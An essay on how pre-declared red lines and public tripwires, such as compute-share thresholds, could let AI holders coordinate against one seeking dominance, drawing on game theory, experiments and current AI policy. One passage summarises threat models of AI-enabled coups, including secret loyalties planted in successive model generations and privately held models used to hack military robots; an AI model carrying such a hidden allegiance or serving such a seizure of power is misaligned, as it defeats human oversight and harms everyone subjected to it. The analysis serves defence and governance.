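# Red lines and public tripwires declared in advance as a way to coordinate a response to an actor seeking dominance through AI

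## Why coalitions act late, and what a line declared in advance adds

A red line is a limit declared in advance, with a warning that crossing it will bring a response. Governments have long drawn such lines over troops, weapons and borders. Since about 2024, scientists, campaigners and some governments have proposed red lines for AI too, mostly to stop AI systems from causing disasters or helping people cause them. Red lines might also help several parties with capable AI act together against one among them that is trying to dominate the rest.

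Suppose six such parties, some of them companies and some states, each own about a sixth of the world's AI computing power. This section calls them holders, since each has capable AI of its own and could join a response to one of the others. One holder then begins to add two percentage points to its share every month, and after seventeen months it has just over half. The other five can see this happening. They could refuse to sell it chips, shut it out of their markets or pool their own AI for defence. Suppose also that any three of them acting together could stop it. A holder that acts with fewer than two partners loses a large customer and makes an enemy of the strongest party in the world, without stopping it. So each would join a response if enough others did, but none wants to go first.

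No event in those seventeen months marks when the five holders should start to respond. Month nine looks much like month eight, so a holder that was content to wait in month eight has hardly any new reason to act in month nine, and it expects the others to reason the same way. Each extra month of waiting does little harm, but the harm adds up, and a response that would have worked comfortably at 25 percent may be hopeless at 50. This can happen even if none of the five is foolish or secretly on the sixth holder's side.

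Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) similarly forecasts that rapid progress on governing AI in general may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too great to ignore. Acting late after an accident can still prevent the next one, but when a party gets harder to resist every month, the crisis that unites everyone else may come after resistance has stopped working.

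### Focal points and common knowledge

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people match one another's choices when they cannot talk. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described asking people in New Haven, Connecticut, where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City without having agreed on a place or time. More than half picked the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. When he asked people to call heads or tails and match an unseen partner, 36 of 42 called heads. People picked Grand Central because they expected the other person to pick it, even though many other places in New York were just as good for waiting. Schelling called such an option a focal point.

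The five holders need to agree on a time to act more than on a place. A share of 25 percent is no better as a threshold than 24 or 27, but if all five have named 25 beforehand, each can expect the others to act in the month the share reaches it, which they couldn't expect before. The line has to be noticeable and the same for everyone, but it doesn't have to be in the ideal spot. Schelling's respondents had a shared habit to draw on, since trains from New Haven run into Grand Central. Holders in different countries, with different fears, may have no such habit, which is a reason to declare a line openly instead of hoping that everyone will settle on the same one.

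The five holders also need to know that the others have seen the crossing. Suppose the sixth holder passes 25 percent and each of the five learns of it secretly from its own intelligence service. The first holder cannot tell whether the second has had the same report, so it cannot count on the second to act. A private note from the second would settle that doubt, but the second could not be sure that the note had arrived, and neither would know what the other three had heard. The five lack common knowledge, which means that everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Private messages rarely produce common knowledge, but a public announcement does so at once, because each holder hears the news and sees the others hear it. A published finding could therefore set off a response where five secret reports of the same number would not. The political scientist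 Barry Weingast modelled citizens in much the same position when a ruler overreaches.

### The parts of a tripwire

If the five holders have warned only that they will not tolerate "excessive" computing power held by any one holder, then when the time comes they must still decide whether the sixth holder's share is excessive and what to do about it, and the sixth holder will argue about both. A tripwire is a red line tied to an observable measurement or event and to a response fixed beforehand, so little is left to decide once it is crossed. The five holders might declare, for example, that if the agreed inspectors find that any holder has more than 25 percent of the world's AI computing power, the inspectors will publish the finding within a week, and all the other holders will stop selling chips to that holder until its share falls.

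That sentence has four parts. The trigger variable is what the inspectors watch, here a share of computing power, but it could also be a test score or an event such as a cancelled election. The line is the 25 percent. The announcement is the published finding, and the response is the embargo. Each part can fail even if the others work. The sixth holder might hide chips, or find a way to gain power that needs fewer of them. It might stop at 24.9 percent. It might frighten or divide the inspectors. Even if the finding comes out on time, the chip sellers might keep selling because they need the revenue.

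### What AI adds to the problem

The argument so far could apply to any rising power. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give reasons to think that with AI the time for resisting could run out without people noticing. They observe that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. AI systems that could do those jobs, and that obeyed one person, would remove this check. Strikes and civil disobedience would also lose their force, since the ruler could replace the strikers.

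They describe two further dangers. The head of an AI company could direct its systems to build a secret loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to later ones, until systems with a hidden allegiance were running inside an army. Or a few executives or officials could keep the strongest systems to themselves and use them to design weapons, hack military robots or find weak points in a constitution. All of this assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in such fields, far beyond what existed when they wrote in April 2025. Hidden loyalties and private access to an unreleased model are both hard to detect from outside, which makes it hard to draw a red line around either.

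They write that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, which bears directly on the six holders. In those cases, most of the army did not have to support the coup, only stay out of it. Units that are each waiting to see what the others do will stay out without anyone persuading them.

On a more hopeful view, wide ownership of capable AI itself provides protection, because many parties would have systems nearly as good as the leader's and could defend themselves. Forethought's report partly supports this view. It rates the danger as significantly higher where a single project has no close rival, and it recommends sharing frontier capabilities with several independent parties and buying military AI from more than one supplier. But it also finds a serious risk where several companies are equally capable, because their executives,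 or senior officials, could still exploit their positions.

The example of the six holders shows another gap in the hopeful view. Wide ownership gives five of them the means to resist the sixth but leaves open when they should use those means. A declared line helps only if the five could stop the sixth together but none could do it alone, which is roughly the world the hopeful view describes. If any one of them could stop the sixth alone, they would not need a signal, and if all five together could not, a signal would be useless.

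### The idea in AI policy

The phrase "red line" entered AI policy through a concern other than one actor seeking dominance. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) records that leading scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing in March 2024 and called for red lines in AI development to prevent catastrophe. By December of that year, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published their own capability thresholds.

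That month Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, tried to put the choice of thresholds on a firmer footing. His setting is the if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, then protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays the model if they are not. The tripwire is the X. A good one, on his criteria, connects to a plausible account of how harm would come about, needs protections that are hard to build, and could arrive fairly soon. It should also be definite enough for someone to design a test around. The damage has to be large: he looked for a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing over $10 billion. Six candidates came out of this:

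- advising a nonexpert on making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction
- helping a moderately resourced state to far more damaging weapons of that kind
- making professional persuasion dramatically cheaper for its effect
- greatly strengthening such a state's cyber operations
- greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws
- automating or greatly accelerating AI research itself

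Karnofsky set aside enforcement, transparency and accountability, so the sketch covers the trigger variable and the line in some detail and the announcement in much less.

The largest campaign, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, began on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. It is run by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, a policy organisation, and urges governments to agree on red lines with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. By July 2026 more than 300 prominent people had signed, including 15 winners of Nobel or Turing prizes and the chief scientist of OpenAI. In a comment under *Global call for AI red lines signed by Nobel laureates*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the organisers said they had left out the word "extinction" because it would have kept most heads of state and organisations from signing.

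The campaign uses "red line" in a narrower sense than a warning backed by a response. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a companion piece on the OECD's AI policy site, defines red lines as non-negotiable prohibitions, either on how people use AI or on how AI systems behave. The campaign gives ten examples, including letting AI launch nuclear weapons, mass surveillance, and systems that copy themselves without permission, but it endorses none in particular and leaves the exact definitions to scientists and diplomats. Its headline demand is a working agreement by the end of 2026, but its suggested next steps would by then have produced only a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching them.

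Some of the people who would have to do the defining met in London on 4 December 2025, at a session of the Athens Roundtable, a yearly conference on AI and the rule of law. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, 76 experts from 16 countries sorted the dangers into seven domains:

- manipulation and children's safety
- loss of control
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
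- cyberattack
- AI in charge of critical infrastructure
- autonomous weapons
- human rights and justice

They had more trouble with the lines themselves. They observed that AI already helps to improve AI and that the process is continuous, so any limit on it will look arbitrary and invite dispute. The answers from Schelling's respondents suggest that an arbitrary line can still coordinate people, but only once they have accepted it. Participants expected governments and companies to invoke national security, and many warned that without technical means of verification red lines could become purely symbolic. One of their proposals, which comes close to a tripwire, would automatically bring in stricter limits when a system's capabilities reach certain milestones, but they left the milestones undefined. They broadly preferred gradual alignment through procurement rules and existing law to waiting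 for a treaty.

With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments have talked about AI a great deal but have not reached the agreement the campaign asked for. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) counts 128 of 194 speeches that raised AI at this year's General Assembly, compared with five delegations four years earlier. At the Security Council on 23 September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." The United States and China did make a narrow deal on AI incidents.

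The closest heads of government have come to a public tripwire is a statement of 21 September, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its 22 signatories want UN members to explore an institution able to "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed." This links a line to a response, but the statement names no thresholds and the response is a meeting. Neither the United States nor China signed. In November, nine states and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which promises common evaluations, incident reports and rapid alerts but sets no red lines. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for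 multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That deadline is almost a year later than the campaign's.

### Few lines against a would-be dominant actor

Hardly any of these lines addresses a party seeking power over the others. The OECD piece gives power-seeking as an example of something hard to define, but it means power-seeking by an AI system. Its suggested wording would cover any action that leaves the system with "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future." Applied to a company or a state, that would describe ordinary growth. The London experts discussed "secret loyalty", meaning systems covertly built to serve their provider instead of their user, but they classed it as manipulation. Bans on mass surveillance or on AI persuasion aimed at elections would hamper an aspiring ruler, but an executive who kept the world's most capable model for private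 use could respect all ten of the campaign's examples.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that national prohibitions address what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do, so enforcement has to wait for harm. That delay may be acceptable for fraud, but in a seizure of power the coalition would get its signal at about the time it had lost its chance to respond.

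Karnofsky's sixth tripwire, the automation of AI research, looks like the exception, because Forethought expects that this capability could also let one project race ahead of its rivals. But under an if-then commitment, the developer responds by guarding the model more closely and perhaps holding back its release. That keeps the model from thieves and terrorists but leaves it with the few people inside the company. If those people are the ones seeking dominance, the other holders need a different response to the same trigger, one that includes security that also binds senior executives and access for independent parties who could push back.

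## How an agreed line makes joint action possible

The five holders facing the sixth must each decide whether to join a response that succeeds if at least three of them act. Suppose a holder that acts gains 4 if the response succeeds and loses 6 if it fails, and one that stays out gets 0 either way. The numbers are invented, but they reflect how much a failed embargo would hurt those who joined it.

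A holder that acts needs at least two of the other four to act as well. If the chance of that is q, the average payoff from acting is 4q − 6(1 − q) = 10q − 6. This is negative when q is below 0.6, so a holder acts only if it thinks q is at least 0.6.

Suppose a holder thinks that each of the other four will act with probability 0.5, and that they will decide independently. Of the sixteen equally likely combinations of their choices, one has nobody acting and four have only one holder acting, so at least two act in the other eleven. The chance of having enough partners is therefore 11/16, or about 0.69, which is high enough for the holder to act. If it gives each of the others only a 0.4 probability of acting, the chance falls to 0.52 and it stays out. It switches from staying out to acting when the probability it gives each of the others reaches about 0.445.

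A small change in what a holder expects of the others can therefore reverse its decision, even if the payoffs stay the same. These expectations also tend to come true. If all five give one another a 0.4 chance of acting, all five stay out, but if they give one another a 0.5 chance, all five act. In game theory, an equilibrium is an outcome in which no party could do better by changing only its own choice. All five acting is an equilibrium, since each gets 4 and would get 0 by dropping out. None acting is also an equilibrium, since anyone who acted alone would lose 6. The five can remain in this worse equilibrium even when they all know the better one exists.

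An agreed line helps the five holders act at the same time. Suppose all five are determined to act at some point in the seventeen months of the sixth holder's rise, but each picks its month at random, and a response works only if three of them start together. A holder then has about a 2 percent chance of finding at least two others acting in its month, so the response would almost certainly fail despite their determination. Suppose instead that they have agreed to act in the month after inspectors report a share above 25 percent, and each thinks each of the others has an 80 percent chance of keeping its word. The chance of having enough partners rises to 97 percent, and the average gain from acting is 3.7. This improvement comes entirely from what the holders expect of each other, since the embargo costs as much as before and the sixth holder is just as strong.

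If the holders decide separately, each needs to see only a 0.5 probability that any other holder will act. If the other four will all follow Washington, they will act together or not at all, and a holder needs to see at least a 0.6 probability that they will act. Partners with their own reasons for keeping the agreement are therefore safer than partners who all follow the same leader. The five also need to use the same measurement of the share, because if each measured it separately, small errors would make them doubt again whether the others would act.

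### When those who stay out also benefit

All five holders would be safer if the sixth stopped growing, including any that kept selling it chips, but the example so far has assumed that a holder that stays out gains nothing from the others' success. Suppose instead that success is worth 6 to each of the five, and that a responder loses 2 in sales. A responder still gets 4, as before, but a holder that stays out now gets the full 6 whenever three of the others act without it.

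| Chance that each other holder acts | Chance that at least two of the four act | Average advantage of acting, if only responders benefit | Average advantage of acting, if all five benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.52 | −0.8 | −1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | +0.9 | −1.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.82 | +2.2 | −0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 | +3.7 | −1.2 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | +4.0 | −2.0 |

When all five holders benefit from a successful response whether or not they take part, a holder is never better off acting, however likely it thinks the others are to act. If it trusts them little, it fears the response will fail, and if it trusts them a lot, it expects them to succeed without its help. A line that only raised trust would therefore change a holder's reason for staying out, but wouldn't get it to act.

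The five could deal with this by naming three among them who must respond. Each of those three would know that the response fails without it, so it would choose 4 over 0, and the other two would get 6 without responding. But the named three may resent the bargain, and the sixth holder would know exactly whom to threaten or bribe. Alternatively, the five could design an embargo that works only if everyone joins. Nobody could then free-ride, but each would need to see about a 0.88 probability of each of the others joining before it acted, and a single holdout could make the response fail.

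A better remedy might be to keep part of the benefit for responders, for example by having them pool their defensive AI and shut out anyone who kept trading with the sixth holder. That would move the numbers back towards those in the third column, but not all the way, because the main benefit is that the sixth holder cannot dominate anyone, and holders who did not join the response would enjoy that too.

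### A ruler who buys off one group

While the others are deciding, the sixth holder can offer one of them cheap access to its best models, or a share of the profits, in return for staying out. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) studies this danger in a game between a sovereign and two groups of citizens, A and B. The sovereign can take wealth from one group or both, and the groups then decide at the same time whether to challenge it. The sovereign fails if both groups challenge. If only one does, the sovereign succeeds and that group ends up worse off than if it had not challenged.

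*Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) describes a laboratory version of this game with simple payoffs. A group that the sovereign robs loses 6, of which 3 goes to the sovereign and 3 is wasted. A group that challenges the sovereign loses 1, whether or not the challenge works.

If the sovereign robs both groups, A and B are in the same position as the five holders, and each would challenge if it expected the other to. The sovereign is safer robbing A alone and giving B 1 of the 3. B would lose that 1 and another 1 by challenging, so it does not challenge. A knows this and does not challenge either. A ends up 6 worse off, B 1 better off and the sovereign 2 better off. If they play only once and care only about their own payoffs, the sovereign robs someone in every equilibrium. Talking beforehand does not help, since A has no reason to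 believe B's promise to join in.

Weingast's solution depends on the game being repeated for a long time. Suppose that both groups challenge every transgression, whichever of them is the victim. If either ever fails to, neither will challenge again, and the sovereign will rob both in every later round. If B takes the bribe, it now gains 2 in this round, the 1 it receives and the 1 it saves by not challenging, but loses 6 in every later round. Refusing is the better choice as long as a group values a payoff in the next round at more than a quarter of the same payoff today. The sovereign expects both groups to challenge, so it leaves them alone. No outside power has to enforce this, so it is a useful model for holders who have no world government above them.

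The same repeated game also has an equilibrium in which the sovereign robs A for ever and B never objects. To reach the better one, A and B must agree on what counts as a transgression, which is hard to do in the moment. A tax that A calls robbery may look fair to B, particularly when B receives some of the money. Weingast argued that a constitution, or a pact between rival elites, can define transgressions beforehand. He applied the model to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688–89, after which the Declaration of Rights listed things that no king was allowed to do, such as raising taxes without Parliament's consent. With such a list, each side can expect the other to recognise a breach even when it hurts only one of them.

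In the example of the five holders, the sixth would have to buy three of them to make a response impossible, but buying one or two could make a response much harder. When all five are free to act, a holder will join only if it thinks each of the others has at least about a 0.445 probability of acting. Once everyone knows that one holder has sold out, the required probability rises to 0.57 for the remaining four, and once two have sold out, it rises to 0.77 for the remaining three. Even a rumour of a side deal would raise it somewhat. Weingast's argument suggests that the five should treat the offer of a side deal as a crossing of the line, so that it triggers the response earlier instead of undermining it. That would deter only offers that the others are likely to discover.

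### Laws and election dates as signals

A list of forbidden acts can restrain a ruler even when no court can enforce it. In *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (2000), the legal scholar Richard McAdams gave an explanation that does not depend on force. He imagined drivers with no custom about which side of the road to use. If the government announces "Drive on the right", people will do so even without a penalty, because each expects the others to keep right and nobody wants a collision. Drivers do not have to respect the government for this to work, but they do need to know that everyone has heard the announcement and that there is only one. McAdams thought law was well suited to the job because it usually gets wide publicity and seldom has a rival of equal prominence.

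By that standard, there are too many proposed AI red lines. Karnofsky, the Global Call and the experts in London each produced a different list. Any of these lists may be sensible, but having three of them does little to help a holder know which line the others will act on.

Schelling's surveys of how people match each other's choices were informal. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) ran a more careful test in *The Nature of Salience*. They asked 88 people to name a flower, with no reward that depended on the answer, and 35.2 percent wrote "rose". Another 90 people could earn more by matching an unseen partner, and 66.7 percent of them wrote "rose". The chance that two random people would both write it was about 12 percent in the first group and 44 percent in the second. Many in the second group probably thought of another flower first but wrote "rose" because they expected their partner to.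 The group trying to match did significantly better at it on 19 of the 20 questions.

A suggestion from outside can help even more. In one experiment that McAdams cites, pairs of players choosing among three equally good options matched 40 percent of the time when left alone and 98 percent of the time when the experimenters recommended one. In another, with groups of four, the rate rose from 17.8 to 78.9 percent when a randomly chosen player could send suggestions to the rest. These were easy cases because nobody cared which option won.

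Coordination can fail outside the laboratory even in easy cases. The New Rambler's *Compliance on the Cheap*, a review of McAdams's work, points out that the same traffic signs work well in some countries and badly in others. In the reviewer's home town in India, most drivers treated a stop sign as a suggestion. A sign coordinates people who already expect others to heed signs. Holders that have seen one another ignore earlier international agreements may likewise treat a new red line as a suggestion.

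In *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2011), the political scientist James Fearon identified a signal that is harder to ignore. He started from the puzzle of why citizens bother with elections. If the threat of rebellion can force a ruler to hold elections, citizens could presumably use the same threat to get good government directly.

Fearon's answer was that citizens usually cannot see what the ruler has done to everyone else. In his model, set out in a 2006 working version of the paper, the ruler divides a fixed sum among many citizens in each period and keeps whatever is left. Anyone who protests loses something by it, and the ruler falls if enough citizens protest at once. Each citizen sees only his or her own share. Someone who receives nothing cannot tell whether the ruler has robbed the whole country or just a few people, and so cannot guess how many others are angry. He proved that if small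 protests also go unnoticed, the ruler keeps everything in every equilibrium.

Elections help because everyone knows when the next one is due, so a ruler who cancels it or blatantly rigs it gives every citizen the same signal at the same moment. The vote also pools what citizens privately know about how the ruler has treated them. With elections, the model has equilibria in which citizens do as well as they would if they could all see everything the ruler did. Elections also prevent some needless revolts. Where citizens' welfare depends partly on luck, they would otherwise have to rebel occasionally, even against an honest ruler, to keep the threat of revolt credible. With elections, a ruler who loses can leave office without a revolt.

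The fixed date makes this attractive for AI holders. The five could agree that inspectors will visit every holder's data centres each January and publish their findings by March. If the sixth holder turned the inspectors away, the others could treat the refusal as crossing the line, without needing to know its share of computing power. A term limit has the same advantage. The word "blatantly" is the weak spot, because a ruler who rigs an election slightly, or a holder that welcomes the inspectors but hides one building from them, brings back the uncertainty that a fixed date should have removed.

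### Resistance in the laboratory

Cason and Mui tested Weingast's game on students at two universities. They ran 42 sessions with 378 people and compared them with earlier sessions involving another 144. Each group had one leader and two responders, and a session lasted around fifty rounds. Cason and Mui kept rulers and resistance out of the instructions, so leaders chose an "earnings square" and responders chose X or Y. All participants earned real money.

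In the baseline, the experimenters reshuffled the groups every round and the responders could not communicate. By the later rounds, leaders robbed at least one responder 92.5 percent of the time. They nearly always robbed one and paid off the other, because they had learned early on that robbing both often provoked joint resistance.

Weingast's solution relies on repetition, which helped less than one might hope. The rate fell to 67.4 percent when the same three people stayed together for all fifty rounds, and was 79.8 percent when groups lasted eight rounds. When a die roll decided each round whether a group would continue, the rate was 87.9 percent, not significantly different from the baseline.

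In other sessions, each responder could send the other the message "X" or "Y" before choosing. The messages were not binding, and the leader could not see them. Even so, they brought the rate down to 75.3 percent among people who met a new group every round, about as good as the best result from repetition alone. When the same people stayed together for fifty rounds and could also send messages, the rate fell below 45 percent, a large improvement on 92.5 percent but still high.

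The message from the responder who had taken the bribe mattered most. The two responders resisted together between 48 and 70 percent of the time when both signalled that they intended to resist, but at most 4 percent of the time when the bribed responder did not signal this. The five holders should probably care more about pledges from the sixth holder's best customers than about pledges from its bitterest rivals, who will want to resist anyway.

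Repeated play also let leaders take revenge on responders who resisted. Cason and Mui looked at eight-round groups in which the leader usually succeeded in exploiting a responder. In nine of these groups, only the bribed responder resisted in the first round, and in eight of the nine the leader then made that responder the victim. To test how much the fear of revenge mattered, the experimenters shuffled the responders' labels every round so that the leader could not tell who had resisted. Bribed responders then resisted 30.2 percent of the time instead of 12.8 percent, and joint resistance rose from 8.4 to 24.8 percent.

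The risk of revenge complicates the case for doing everything in public. The holders need to know that they have all seen the line crossed, but each will be more willing to push for a response if the sixth cannot see who did so. They might publish the line, the measurement and the decision but vote in secret. Secrecy is harder to maintain if three holders are named in advance as having to respond, so naming them to prevent free-riding may make revenge easier.

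Two features of these experiments make them harder to apply to AI. First, the players were individuals, whereas holders are large organisations. However, Cason and Mui (2015), in *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*, replaced each player with a group and found the same rates of robbery and resistance, and communication could still help. Second, the responders sent their messages after the leader had moved, when one of them already had a bribe. Holders who declare a line make their promises before any of them has been tempted. Promises are easier to make at that stage, so the other holders may give them less weight.

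### Holders with unequal stakes

An experiment in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) is discouraging for anyone who hopes to rely on focal points. Pairs of players each chose X or Y and won a prize only if they matched. When a match on either letter paid both players $5, 76 percent chose X, so two random players would have matched 64 percent of the time. In another version, matching on X paid Player 1 $5 and Player 2 $6, and matching on Y paid them the other way round. Most players chose the letter that could pay them the extra dollar, with only 33 percent of Player 1s choosing X, against 61 percent of Player 2s. The expected matching rate fell to 46 percent, slightly below the 50 percent that tossing coins would give.

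In one experiment, higher stakes helped people coordinate only when their interests were aligned. In *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, Parravano and Poulsen (2015) had 288 students try to pick the same letter, A or B, for prizes of about 50 pence, £5 or £15. With equal prizes, the matching rate was 74.6 percent at the lowest stake, 71.6 percent at the middle one and 95.8 percent at the highest. When one player stood to gain 20 percent more from A and the other 20 percent more from B, the rate was about 50 percent at every stake.

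Each AI holder wants something slightly different. One that sells chips to the sixth holder would like the line at 30 percent, while one that competes directly with the sixth holder would prefer 20. If they wait to choose a line until the sixth holder has reached 22 percent, each may press for the line that suits it, and they may fail to agree on any line, even though the outcome is important.

The best reply is that declaring a line in advance lets holders have this quarrel when it does less harm. The players in these experiments could not talk, trade concessions or settle anything beforehand, and had only the letters to go on. A review, *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*, notes that researchers have often used one-shot games with limited communication for experimental control. By contrast, holders could haggle for months over whether to set the line at 20 or 30. Once they have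 settled on 25 and the sixth holder passes it, they choose between acting together and doing nothing, and no longer between two lines that each have supporters. Even the holder that wanted 30 may prefer a successful response at 25 to no response.

There is some evidence that people will accept a signal that goes against them. McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, used a game in which two players each either insist or give way. If only one insists, that player gets $2 and the other gets nothing. If both give way, they get $1 each, and if both insist, they lose $1 each. In the equilibrium where each insists half the time, they average 50 cents each. If both obeyed a random signal that picked the winner, they would average $1 each. Both therefore benefit from agreeing in advance to obey the signal, but once it comes, the player it went against has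 a motive to ignore it.

Players met a new, anonymous partner each round and could ignore the signal. Even so, when the experimenters spun a pointer in front of everyone, the outcome it landed on became more common. A recommendation from another participant also worked, and it worked significantly better than the pointer if that participant had earned the role on merit. The player the signal went against had a good reason to comply, because if the other player was going to insist, giving way cost nothing and fighting cost a dollar. The experiment was small, with two sessions of 10 to 14 people for each kind of signal, but it comes closer to the holders' situation than the choice between X and Y does, because the players had a public signal to follow.

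Holders can agree on where to put the line and still have different amounts to lose. If a holder gains G from success and loses L from failure, it acts only when the chance of having enough partners is at least L/(G + L). With a gain of 4 and a loss of 6, that is 0.6. A chip maker that relies heavily on the sixth holder's orders might lose 16 from a failed embargo, and would need 0.8. The others could promise to buy its unsold chips, and if that cut its loss to 6, it would need only 0.6 like everyone else. Negotiating this compensation may help the coalition more than negotiating whether the line should be at 24 or 26 percent. Compensation will not win over a holder that would be better off under the sixth holder's dominance, so there have to be enough others to act without that holder.

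The five also have to act together from the start. Dong, Montero and Possajennikov (2017) studied games in which a group does only as well as its least committed member. A leader who recommended more effort, or set an example, had some success with new groups but could not raise effort in groups that had already settled into low effort, because some members did not follow. If the five do not respond to one crossing, they may find it much harder to act on the next, even with a better-drafted line.

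Finally, the line has to apply to different kinds of actors. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that limits on warfare depend on things both sides have, such as civilians, cities and borders, and that humans and AI systems might lack such common ground. Companies and states have a milder version of this problem. A line against cancelling national elections can't apply to a company, and one based on market share may not apply to a state. Both can own computing power, which is one reason people looking for a common line so often start there.

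## Lines drawn on computing power and market share

Several AI laws already draw a line on computing power, but they measure the amount of computation a developer uses to train one model. The five holders want to know how much of the world's AI computing power the sixth owns, because it can use that power to train models, run them or do research. A company can work out its training computation from its own records, but working out its share of the world's computing power also requires counting everyone else's chips.

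### Counting the operations in a training run

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single addition or multiplication. A language model in training reads text in small pieces called tokens and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine what it does. For each token, every parameter costs about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the error passes back through the model to correct it. The usual estimate is therefore:

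training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) estimate a language model's training compute by multiplying 6 by the number of parameters by the number of training tokens. In their example, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens uses about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. By the same formula, a model with 400 billion parameters would reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the best-known line in the EU's AI Act, after about 4.2 trillion tokens.

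Developers can also calculate the number of operations from the hardware, by multiplying together the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. Nvidia's H100 chip performs at most 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 10,000 of them would take about 23 days to perform 10²⁵ operations. An outsider who knows how many chips a company has and how long they ran can make this estimate without seeing the model.

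Neither method is exact. The Commission accepts estimates within a margin of 30 percent, so a developer could honestly report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a run that took 1.04 × 10²⁵. A regulator can tolerate this error because it can ask for more information. Five holders deciding whether to start an embargo would probably want to agree in advance on how to treat an estimate that close to the line.

### Why compute is an attractive thing to count

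A developer has to reserve chips and electricity long before a large training run, so it knows in advance roughly how much compute the run will take, but it often does not know what the model will be able to do until training is over. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, says this is why governments, which want to examine a model before it can do harm or be stolen, use compute as a stand-in for capability.

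Large training runs are also physically conspicuous. Belfield thought that by 2030 the largest might need tens of millions of H100-class chips and five gigawatts of power, about what a city of a million people uses. Many steps in making the chips are handled by only one to three companies worldwide, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for the goods that nuclear exporters control. Belfield admitted that the case for counting compute would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread training over many sites.

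Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, considered several other triggers for a worldwide pause in training. They rejected tests of dangerous capabilities as the main trigger because nobody can design a test for a danger that nobody has thought of. They also rejected memory speed and the speed of the links between chips. Both affect how much a cluster can really do, but they are too complicated and variable to give a clear signal.

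A round number helps too, because a whole power of ten is easy to remember and hard to mistake for a neighbouring figure. It stands out much as Grand Central did as a meeting place for Schelling's respondents, though nobody has shown that 10²⁵ is a more dangerous amount of training than 8 × 10²⁴. Unfortunately, European lawmakers chose one such number, 10²⁵, and American lawmakers chose another, 10²⁶.

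### The lines now in law

Under the AI Act, the EU presumes that a model is among the most advanced, and so poses "systemic risk", if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that line or learning that it will, so the notice can be due before training begins. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

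The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but it must prove this, and promising good safeguards is not a valid ground. Its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the line if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The developer can ask for a review of that designation after six months. Officials therefore still have to decide a model's case after it crosses 10²⁵, which is sensible regulation but leaves more room for argument than a tripwire should.

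The Act may cover some models that a company uses only internally, and Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that such models are out of scope. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, using a model internally can count as placing it on the EU market if the company needs it to provide a product or service, or if its use affects the rights of people in the Union. The Act could therefore apply to an executive who kept the best model private and used it to improve the company's products, but it might not apply to one who used the model only to plan a seizure of power on another continent.

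The EU's line has had real consequences since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later, its AI Office sent developers their first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Losing the European market would hurt a company as much as many embargoes would. But only the Commission can impose that penalty, and because crossing the line is legal, it would be punishing the developer for breaking the rules.

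California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model by the time they release it. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

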